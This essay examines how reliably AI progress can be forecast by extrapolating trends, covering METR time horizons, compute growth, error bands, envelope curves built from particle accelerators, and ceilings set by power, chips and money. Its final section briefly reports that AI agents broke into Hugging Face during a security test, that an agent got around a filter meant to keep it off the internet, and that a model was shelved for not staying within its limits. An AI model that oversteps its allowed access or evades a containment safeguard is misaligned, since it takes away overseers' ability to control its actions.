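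In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani challenged METR's trend on these grounds in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* METR had argued that S-curves fitted to its data placed the halfway point far in the future. Ge and his co-authors fitted an S-curve to the data then available and found that the halfway point had already passed. They also proposed a model in which a system's basic abilities and its reasoning abilities improve at separate rates, which they argued implied a slowdown soon. They said they were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rival forecast.

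Later measurements can test the paper's curve. A logistic curve that has passed its halfway point can at most double. The longest horizon in METR's January 2026 table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, so a curve that passes near that point after its halfway date must level off below about 11 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, was about 12 hours, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May was at least 16. Neither result alone shows that the fitted ceiling was too low, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 includes values below 11 hours and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Together, the two results, both available within three months of publication, make it likely that the ceiling was too low.

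In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. But the failure of an 11-hour ceiling is weak evidence against a 1,000-hour ceiling, and the more general warning about fragility still applies.

### The starting year

Forecasters who agree on an exponential still have to decide which measurements to include. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days when they fitted all the leading models since 2019, but 143 days when they fitted only the models of 2024. METR's January 2026 table lists doubling times of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 since 2023 and 88.6 since 2024.

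A working month of 167 hours is 31 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.97 doublings away. The next table extends each rate from that model, which was released in November 2025. The table's dates and horizons are calculated from METR's figures, but METR did not publish them as forecasts.

| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
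| 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | 80 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | 310 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | 2,150 hours |

The first and last dates are seventeen months apart. By the end of 2027, the longest horizon in the table is more than a year of work and the shortest is two weeks, a 27-fold difference. All three rows use the same latest measurement, so the choice of starting year accounts for the whole difference.

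In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's true horizon is 20% lower, reaching a month-long horizon takes another third of a doubling. That delays the dates by one to two months if the doubling times stay the same, though the correction would also lengthen the doubling times slightly. The delay is small compared with the seventeen months.

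There are good arguments for starting the fit late. If developers have changed how they build AI systems, older data describe a process that no longer exists. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay well above the long-run trend. If the old trend still held, a gap that large would arise less than once in a hundred times (p = 0.006). They thought this might mean that progress had sped up in 2024 and early 2025.

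But a late start leaves fewer models and a shorter period, so a single strong or weak model can swing the slope. Forecasters may also be tempted to choose the start after looking at the chart. If they begin the fit where a steep stretch begins, they will usually find a steep slope, and the ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for how they chose the start. The longest time horizons, which most influence the recent end of the line, are also the ones METR measures least well.

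The starting year also matters because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an estimated horizon of about 4 minutes, so a fit that begins in 2023 starts inside that stretch, where part of the measured growth required little improvement in the models. This could make growth in the fits that start in 2023 and 2024 look faster than the underlying improvement, though it has little bearing on the pace after the leading models passed 30 minutes.

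Later data lend some support to the middle row. Malo, Yu and Qiu (*The Customer Is the Builder*, 2026) used METR's horizons to study whether companies might write their own software instead of buying it. They found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's estimate nine months earlier.

The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as the dates. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source software projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days. They suspected that the time estimates for the easier problems were too short, which would steepen the line. On their original tasks, the doubling time for 80% success was 204 days, nearly the same as for 50%. Changing the tasks and the dates is therefore a better test of whether the trend is robust than changing the success rate.

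### "AI and Compute"

The most prominent AI trend before METR's was OpenAI's, and it stopped holding quite quickly. In May 2018, Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*. The paper estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind announced in October 2017. That is about 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.4 months. If compute had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold.

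Amodei and Hernandez thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, though they didn't claim it would last indefinitely. The largest training runs used hardware worth only millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI later added older systems to the chart and found that training compute had grown only about as fast as Moore's law before 2012, so the slope of this curve also depended on the starting year.

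Within weeks, Ryan Carey objected in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, published by AI Impacts, that this growth would become too expensive to sustain. He estimated that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, depending on how much someone was willing to spend and how quickly computing became cheaper.

A chart in Hetman's report uses a method much like Carey's. It forecasts the traffic of American airlines by multiplying separate trends for the miles their planes fly, the number of seats in each plane and the share of seats filled. This helps a forecaster judge how far each factor can go, since the share of seats filled, for example, can't exceed 100%.

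Training compute is roughly the money spent multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. A doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by 11.5 a year. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, so spending must grow by a factor of about 8. At that rate, a developer that spent $10 million on a training run in 2018 would have had to spend $100 billion on one by late 2022.

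Developers fell behind this schedule even sooner than Carey had allowed for. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero had taken a little under 2,000. Training compute had therefore about doubled in 31 months, but on the trend it would have grown more than 500-fold. Alex Lyzhov wrote about the mismatch in a 2021 post, *"AI and Compute" Trend Isn't Predictive of What Is Happening*.

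But training compute kept growing. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 notable systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. In 2024 Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five a year, about the same pace. If the OpenAI trend had held from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, released in March 2023, training compute would have multiplied by more than half a million. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a hundred times AlphaGo Zero's figure.

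Spending also grew, but more slowly than eightfold a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that on this trend they would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Carey's reasoning was sound and would have been a better guide for a forecaster than the line on the chart. But concluding from it that training compute was about to level off would have been a mistake. When a trend's causes cannot sustain it, growth may continue exponentially at a slower rate instead of reaching a plateau, and a forecaster who considers only the original exponential and an S-curve will miss that.

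### How far off extrapolations usually are

One failed trend and one flattened aircraft chart are weak evidence of how often extrapolation works, since people remember the failures. A better test is to apply the same method to many technologies and record every error. Researchers do this with a back-test, in which they give the method only the data available at each past date and compare its forecast with what followed.

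In *Predicting U.S. Fighter Jet Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, Inman, Anderson and Harmon fitted a regression published by Joseph Martino to fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1960, then used it to predict the first flights of those introduced between 1960 and 1982. Another method, which compares each aircraft with the best existing designs instead of an average trend, predicted the dates better. However, the study covered only one type of aircraft, so the difference could be due to luck.

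In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik compared six formulas for how costs fall, using yearly production and unit cost figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. In one formula, a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. In another, Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of the total number built, a pattern the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found in aeroplane production in the 1930s. The other four used each year's output or combined these ideas.

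For each technology, the researchers treated every possible past year as the present, fitted all six formulas to the earlier data and forecast the cost in each later year. They measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so that technologies with very different prices could count equally.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the generalised Moore's law was almost as good because production in most of these industries grew exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20% with every doubling of total production, and total production grows by 20% a year. Production then doubles every 3.8 years, so cost falls by about 5.7% a year. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes.

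In a military example, Hetman's report plots the performance of turbojet engines against the number built, using the formula T = a·iᵇ, where i is the cumulative count and a and b are constants. Hetman thought it might not always be obvious that this relation would hold in the future.

Something similar may apply to AI. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker of METR noted in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that time horizons and compute had both grown exponentially since 2019, so plotting time horizons against dates cannot show whether compute drives the trend. In their model, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. They applied it to OpenAI's projection of its own compute, whose growth slows over time, and forecast a month-long horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would. This result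 depends on the model, particularly its assumption that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. But the paper follows Hetman's recommendation and does the analysis that *AI and Compute* left to Carey.

Nagy and his co-authors also found that the square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% for each year ahead. The error itself therefore grows by more with each additional year.

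In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond turned this kind of result into a formula for error bands. They used the generalised Moore's law, treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant average amount, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes, multiplies that average by τ, and adds the result to the latest value.

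Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. The τ future shocks add up, which contributes σ²τ to the expected squared error, where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The estimate of the average change is also slightly wrong, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the τ years, which contributes σ²τ²/m. The typical error is therefore

σ·√(τ + τ²/m).

The error grows with the square root of τ in short forecasts, where the first term dominates, and in proportion to τ in long ones, where the second term dominates. The next table shows an example with five years of past changes and a yearly shock of 15%.

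| Years ahead | Typical error, in yearly shocks | Forecast is typically off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 4.5 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with forecasts of up to twenty years. Shocks were not independent, because good years tended to follow good years, so Farmer and Lafond widened the bands. After they made that adjustment and divided each technology's errors by its volatility, the errors for all technologies and forecast lengths fell close to one distribution. A forecaster can therefore use a short history of a new technology to estimate how wrong an extrapolation from it is likely to be.

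These bands may not carry over to AI. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, and their data could include only technologies that someone kept producing and recording, so the bands describe products that were already improving and stayed on the market. They also concern cost, which falls by a few per cent a year for most goods and by perhaps 40 or 50% for the fastest-improving, such as transistors. METR's time horizons have grown several-fold every year, over a much shorter period, and the cost data don't show how long growth at that speed lasts.

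### The error bands AI forecasters quote

Kwa and colleagues at METR gave the doubling time of 207 days a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They randomly resampled the task families, the tasks within them and the AI systems' attempts 10,000 times, repeating the whole calculation each time. The interval shows how much the slope might have changed if METR had used other tasks of the same kind. It does not cover the possibility that progress will speed up or slow down.

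Over three years, a doubling time of 240 days gives 4.6 doublings and one of 166 days gives 6.6, so METR's interval extends about one doubling either side of the middle. If growth in a typical year is one doubling above or below average, Farmer and Lafond's simple formula, applied to seven years of data, gives a typical error of √(3 + 9/7), or about 2.1 doublings, for a three-year forecast. That assumption is modest, given that METR's fits imply 1.9 doublings a year since 2019 and 4.1 since 2024. A 95% band would extend roughly twice the typical error on either side, making it about four times as wide as METR's on a logarithmic scale.

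Kwa and colleagues addressed the difference in their text, cautioning that future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work affect any extrapolation. Malo and colleagues likewise call their projections "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching". A reader who copies the chart will probably omit these caveats.

Some forecasters of AI benchmark scores have measured their errors as Farmer and Lafond did. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated scores to models with ten times as much training compute as those in the fit. The average error was 6 percentage points for a benchmark that combines many tasks and 18 points for single tasks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six forecasting methods on 38 language models,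 then used the best one to predict the scores of AI agents. Kwa and colleagues cite both papers as earlier work on AI forecasting. METR's public data would allow the same kind of test on time horizons, but the history is so short that the test could cover forecasts of only a few years.

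## Envelope curves and the limits they meet

Extrapolations often fail because the technique behind the trend reaches its limit. Propeller aircraft could not fly much faster than about 500 miles per hour, for reasons engineers understood. Jets passed that speed easily because they work differently and have different limits. Forecasters in the 1960s therefore tried to extrapolate the whole succession of techniques by extending its envelope curve, the line through the best performance reached at each date.

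### One curve made from many

As Hetman describes the method, the forecaster picks a function, such as moving quickly, and plots an S-curve for each technique that performs it. The envelope is the line that touches each curve in turn. Hetman thought its main advantage was that it doesn't level off when one technique does, because a successor takes over before the older technique has used up its possibilities.

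In an invented example, three techniques have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000. They reach half their ceilings in years 10, 20 and 30, and each grows at first by about 65% a year (k = 0.5 in the logistic formula).

| Year | Technique A | Technique B | Technique C | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 50 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 993 |

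The record rises tenfold between years 10 and 20 and tenfold again by year 30, although technique A stopped improving long before. If every ceiling is r times the previous one and a successor arrives every D years, the envelope grows at a rate of

ln r / D

per year. Here that is 2.3/10, which works out at about 26% a year. The formula doesn't contain k, so the speed at which each technique improves hardly matters. A forecaster who extends the envelope is really predicting how often somebody will invent a successor and how much better it will be.

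In year 30 that forecaster would expect a record of 5,000 by year 40. But no fourth technique arrives, and the record in year 40 is 993. The first 30 years of data would be the same whether or not a fourth technique was coming.

### Particle accelerators

Forecasters' favourite real example came from physics. Accelerators push particles to high energies and smash them into a target. Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts, and one electronvolt is what an electron gains from one volt. M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron with Ernest Lawrence, plotted the energy of each new machine against its start-up year. Symmetry's *Livingston plot* traces the chart to his 1954 book. beamjockey (2009), in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, reproduces a later version from a 1962 book with J. P. Blewett and quotes the comment that "the envelope of the points is remarkably close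 to a straight line". The energy scale is logarithmic, and the line rises tenfold every six years.

Physicists understood why each technique on the chart reached its limit. In a cyclotron, a magnet bends the particles into a spiral while an alternating voltage pushes them at every half-turn. As the particles approach the speed of light, they become heavier and fall out of step with the voltage, which limits protons to roughly 20 million electronvolts. The synchrocyclotron solves this by lowering the voltage's frequency as the particles speed up, but it needs a solid magnet covering the whole spiral, whose weight grows with roughly the cube of its radius. The synchrotron keeps the particles on a fixed ring by strengthening the field as they accelerate, so it needs magnets only along the ring. Strong focusing later narrowed the beam to fit a thinner pipe, which made the magnets smaller and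 cheaper.

Colliders brought the largest gain. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of the energy goes into pushing the debris forwards. When two beams meet head-on, all of it is available for the collision. To put colliders on the same chart, physicists calculate the energy E that a single beam would need to do the same job against a stationary target,

E ≈ W² / (2mc²),

where W is the energy of the head-on collision and mc² is the proton's rest energy, 0.938 billion electronvolts (GeV).

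| Year | Machine | New technique | Energy against a stationary target (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Lawrence and Livingston's first cyclotron | Cyclotron | 0.00008 |
| 1946 | Berkeley 184-inch machine | Synchrocyclotron | 0.19 |
| 1954 | Bevatron, Berkeley | Synchrotron | 6.2 |
| 1960 | Alternating Gradient Synchrotron, Brookhaven | Strong focusing | 33 |
| 1981 | Proton–antiproton collider, CERN | Colliding beams | about 160,000 |
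| 1986 | Tevatron, Fermilab | Superconducting magnets | about 1.7 million |
| 2022 | Large Hadron Collider, CERN | None | about 99 million |

*Big and Small* (2010) puts the total rise in accelerator energy at a factor of 10¹⁰ in the sixty years from 1930, which exactly matches Livingston's rate of tenfold every six years. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) attributes the growth mainly to the succession of new technologies and much less to improvements in existing machines. According to *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011), physicists designed each machine to exceed its predecessor's energy by a factor of two to seven.

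In a 1954 talk, Enrico Fermi extended a version of the curve to 1994 and got an energy of 5 million GeV. He calculated that a machine using the magnets then available would need a ring about 8,000 kilometres in radius, circling the Earth, and would cost $170 billion. In 1994 the Tevatron was running at the equivalent of 1.7 million GeV in a ring about six kilometres in circumference. Livingston's line rises so steeply that this threefold error in energy amounts to less than three years. Fermi's estimate of the machine was much further off because he could only base it on techniques he knew.

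After the Tevatron, growth slowed sharply. The record energy rose 57-fold between 1986 and 2022, whereas at Livingston's pace it would have risen a millionfold. The immediate cause was the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, not a limit in physics. The United States had started to build it in Texas, with a planned collision energy of 40,000 GeV, equivalent to about 850 million GeV against a stationary target. If it had opened by 2002, the curve would have stayed on Livingston's line. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after its estimated cost had passed $11 billion and about $2 billion had been spent.

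The curve for electrons and their antiparticles, positrons, stopped earlier, and physics played a larger part in stopping it. An electron on a circular path radiates energy, and the loss per turn grows with the fourth power of its energy, so doubling the energy in the same ring multiplies the loss by 16. Physics Today (1980) noted that the next electron–positron machines would gain energy more slowly than proton machines, with the German collider PETRA then at 36 GeV. The 1981 summer-school lecture *What can we expect from future accelerators* pointed out that this curve had risen exponentially on one technology alone, the storage ring, and asked whether that could last. CERN's 27-kilometre electron ring reached 209 GeV in 2000, and nobody has built an electron–positron collider with a higher energy since. The lecture's question is worth asking of any envelope curve, and the data already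 on the chart were enough to raise it.

### Ayres and the specialists

Robert Ayres thought forecasters should trust the envelope over the people who knew a technique best. An engineer who works on cyclotrons can accurately explain why cyclotrons will stop improving, but is poorly placed to foresee a device that someone else will build on another principle. Ayres argued that if successors have arrived at a steady rate for decades, that rate is better evidence about the future than any specialist's list of obstacles. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) applied the same reasoning to the whole economy, which he said had a lot of inertia, so the future was more likely to continue past trends than to depart from them.

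The accelerator record supports him for about fifty years. *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, also supports him. It looked for sudden jumps in data from a Livingston chart in a Cornell physics course and found none worth more than ten years of earlier progress, although the machines relied on several quite different techniques. A forecaster needs a smooth record across past changes of technique before extending the line through the next one.

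Ayres's later work complicates the argument. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres 1987) describes technical progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. A breakthrough, often in another field, opens an area where research yields a lot at first and then less and less until the next barrier. This explains why each technique follows an S-curve, and it gives outsiders a reason to expect successors that specialists overlook. But Ayres adds that specialists usually see breakthroughs in their field coming, while outsiders are surprised.

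He also collected cases in which experts had been too optimistic. Physicists expected controlled fusion to follow quickly from the hydrogen bomb, but then discovered previously unknown instabilities in the hot gas. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the best human chess players within ten years. By 1987, Ayres wrote, progress had slowed and nobody was predicting any more how long it would take. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, so Ayres had read too much into a temporary slowdown.

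Ayres's best numerical case is oil refining. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Its successors, introduced in 1922, 1936 and 1942, cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million. They improved performance by 21.7%, 35.3% and 25.3%, which together about doubled it. The envelope kept its pace for three decades, though each step cost more than the one before, and Ayres found no further improvement after 1942.

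### Three weaknesses

People who draw an envelope know which techniques succeeded and leave out those that never set a record, so readers get the impression that a replacement always arrived on time. They also choose the unit. Because E grows with the square of W, plotting accelerators by W, the collision energy, instead of E doubles the time the record takes to rise tenfold, from six years to twelve. Either unit is defensible, but physicists chose between them after they knew about colliders.

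Extending the line also assumes a successor technique that doesn't exist yet. A chart of speed in Hetman's report runs from steam power through cars, aircraft and missiles to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft, on an axis that ends in 2000. Nobody had flown a nuclear rocket by then. The forecasters had in effect added the next techniques to the chart to continue the line.

A third weakness is that the chart doesn't show where the envelope itself will level off. Hetman expected that the envelope would also turn into a logistic curve in the long run, but the records on a chart don't show when. Extending the line without looking elsewhere for limits therefore assumes that there is none within the forecast period. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* is more careful in projecting how far a technology will spread. Because the size of the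 eventual market was unknown, it draws four logistic curves with different ceilings.

Hetman also complained that although most authors recommended envelope curves, and some thought the method could detect coming breakthroughs, the literature had used the same examples for a decade. This made him somewhat doubtful that the method had progressed. Accelerators and vehicle speeds were probably popular examples because they fitted so well, which makes them poor evidence of how well the method works on a technology picked at random.

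### AI records as an envelope

METR and Epoch AI both fit a line through the models that were the best available when they appeared, whatever methods the developers used. This is an envelope curve, whether or not they call it that, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as earlier ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives the clearest series. The first three scores here come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

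| Model | Released | Index | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The apparent speed-up at every step in the four rows is partly an effect of choosing four models. Epoch's fits to all the leaders show one change of pace, in about April 2024, when growth became roughly 90% faster. Since then the record has risen by 14 or 15 points a year.

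Epoch counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The record rose 14 or 15 points a year, so each change added about two points. Accelerator builders multiplied the energy at each step, so it was clear which machine held the record. The steps in AI are small enough that measurement error can sometimes decide which model leads.

Random error also pushes a series of records upwards. Suppose ten models are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, compared with about 0.6 if there are only two models. So a record can rise just because more companies enter, and it never falls when a high score turns out to have been luck. This effect is far too small to explain a rise of 41 points, but it could make a short period of fast progress look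 faster than it was.

The index is also an envelope of benchmarks. Each benchmark has a maximum score of 100% and stops distinguishing the leading models when their scores get close to it. Epoch keeps the index rising by adding harder benchmarks. If it runs out of harder ones, the record will flatten even if the models are still improving.

### Three techniques so far

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Larger models trained on more text with more compute did better, but with diminishing returns, and good text was limited. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there was only one internet. His account of his own technique's limits was sound, as Ayres would have expected from a specialist.

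By then OpenAI was already selling a successor, o1, which it had released in preview in September 2024. Its developers had used reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, giving it problems with checkable answers and strengthening the lines of reasoning that led to correct ones. The o1 model also used more computation when answering, because it first wrote out a long chain of reasoning. Both methods gave developers something new to scale up.

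The match with the accelerators isn't exact, because reinforcement learning adds to pretraining and needs a capable model to start from. But accelerators also combined techniques in a similar way. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, is a synchrotron that uses strong focusing and collides its beams. A new technique counts toward an envelope if it gives the record more room to rise, and the two newer techniques do.

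OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the product of a very large pretraining run, in February 2025. GPT-5 came six months later and was clearly better, but Epoch found in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that it probably took less compute to train. Epoch's explanation was that reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave a better return at that moment, and took less time, than another enormous pretraining run. A plot of the training compute of OpenAI's main models would have turned downwards in 2025, while the capability record continued to rise.

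That favours the envelope over a forecast made from a single input. But Epoch thought the dip would be temporary and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would take more compute as developers did more of it. *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025), by Epoch's Josh You, cites OpenAI's statement that o3 had taken ten times as much compute as o1. If reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon need as much compute as the largest training runs of any kind, and after that it could grow only as fast as total compute.

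Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget of 100 units. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total to 109, a second tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. The third increase adds 900 units, compared with 9 for the first, although each may bring a similar improvement.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and compute, bases his case that progress will slow largely on how much compute the two newer techniques need. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's published charts to compare them and concluded that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute to match the improvement from using 100 times as much at answer time. But the developer or user must pay for the extra compute at answer time again with every question. When ARC Prize tested o3 on its puzzles in December 2024, the score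 rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

If Ord is right, two of the three techniques were cheap to scale for a year or two but are now expensive, and the third was already expensive. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The index shows no sign of a slowdown up to September 2026, which is consistent with his forecast because his date has not yet arrived. Each developer hopes for a fourth technique, and the most likely candidate is AI that does much of the research itself. Extending the index in a straight line assumes that some such technique will work.

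### Ceilings on power, chips and money

Since the records don't show a ceiling, the older forecasters advised looking for one in physics and in budgets. This can also lead to mistaken forecasts. In 2006 Ayres listed seven causes of past economic growth, judged most of them nearly exhausted, and concluded that American growth was almost certainly slowing and could soon stop. A severe recession followed in 2008, and growth since then has been slower than in the late twentieth century. But by 2024 the American economy was roughly 40% larger than when he wrote. Like Carey on training compute, Ayres correctly predicted a slowdown but was wrong that growth might soon stop.

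Setting a ceiling too low does as much damage to a forecast as leaving it out. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis, reports that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels. It also identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating S-curves.

For AI, the most thorough study of limits is Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, which would take the largest run in 2030 to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or 10,000 times GPT-4's. The study estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow by then: electric power, AI chip production, training data, and the delays that arise when very many chips exchange results. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips, but the trend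 could just fit within all four.

The study estimated power needs, for example, by scaling up from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations on a supply of about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. The researchers expected better chips, more efficient arithmetic and longer runs to cut the power needed by a factor of about 24. The larger run would then need about 200 times Meta's power, or some 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

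Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) puts the biggest site, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The largest supply has to grow by a little over 50% a year to reach 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Companies can also spread one training run over several sites. Power therefore looks manageable for the industry, at least on this schedule.

Money is a harder constraint. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring annual spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of current US economic output. That is as absurd as Fermi's ring around the Earth, so spending will grow more slowly well before then. Neither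 calculation shows how capability will respond.

The most immediate shortage has been of memory chips. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, nearly all of which comes from three companies, and Epoch's study had named it as one of the bottlenecks in chip production. SK Hynix, the leading supplier, told investors in October 2025 that it had already sold all its output for 2026. In January 2026 TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55–60% in one quarter. A shortage like this raises the price of compute, while most forecasts of training compute rely on that price falling.

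Epoch's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* (2025) argues that bigger data centres take longer to plan and build. Investors then have to commit larger sums longer before they see any evidence that the previous round paid off, so they will probably become more cautious before scaling reaches any physical limit.

If the compute a dollar buys grows by 40% a year, total compute grows about 2.5-fold a year when spending grows by 77%, and about 1.7-fold when spending grows by 20%. The slower spending growth reduces compute growth from 1.3 doublings a year to 0.75, a cut of about 40%. In the model by Whitfill and his colleagues at METR, which ties time horizons to compute, progress would slow by the same proportion.

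AI forecasters have followed the older field's advice about these ceilings, and have worked out the limits in more detail than Hetman's examples did. Epoch listed the physical limits one by one, with a range for each, and METR's researchers tested what happens to their own trend if its main input slows. The *Technological forecasting* page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, also repeats the general warning that exponentials end.

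The assumption that a successor technique will appear gets less attention. Epoch studied whether developers could continue to scale up training, and largely left open what the extra compute would achieve. That depends on whether present techniques still improve with more compute, which Ord doubts, or on whether someone finds a new one. Forecasters could at least say which techniques the next few years of the trend depend on, as the 1981 lecturer did for electron machines.

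### Stopping on purpose

In the summer of 2026, developers slowed AI training for reasons unrelated to power, chips or returns. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

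OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests.

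Pauses and shelved models barely show up on a chart of record-setting models. A two-week pause is short compared with the seven weeks that usually separate one leader from the next, and a model that its developer shelves is never plotted. If the pauses lengthen, the record will go flat and look like the top of an S-curve. Someone who fits a logistic curve to it will estimate a technical ceiling, even though the flat stretch came from decisions to pause.

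An envelope can keep rising through a pause at one company, just as it can when one technique is exhausted. The lead has changed hands so often that a rival's model would probably take the record within a few months. Data centre construction also continues during a pause, so the next training run may be larger than the one it replaced. A pause that all the leading developers joined would be different. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. But President Trump vowed that month never to "stifle" AI, so a US government limit looked unlikely.

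The Super Collider is the nearest precedent. Its magnets would probably have worked, and the line on Livingston's chart passed through the energy it would have reached. No one could have used a study of superconductors or the energy trend to forecast Congress's vote to cancel it. But a forecaster in 1990 could have written "if Congress continues to pay" beside the line, and METR or Epoch could write a similar condition beside their own trend lines.

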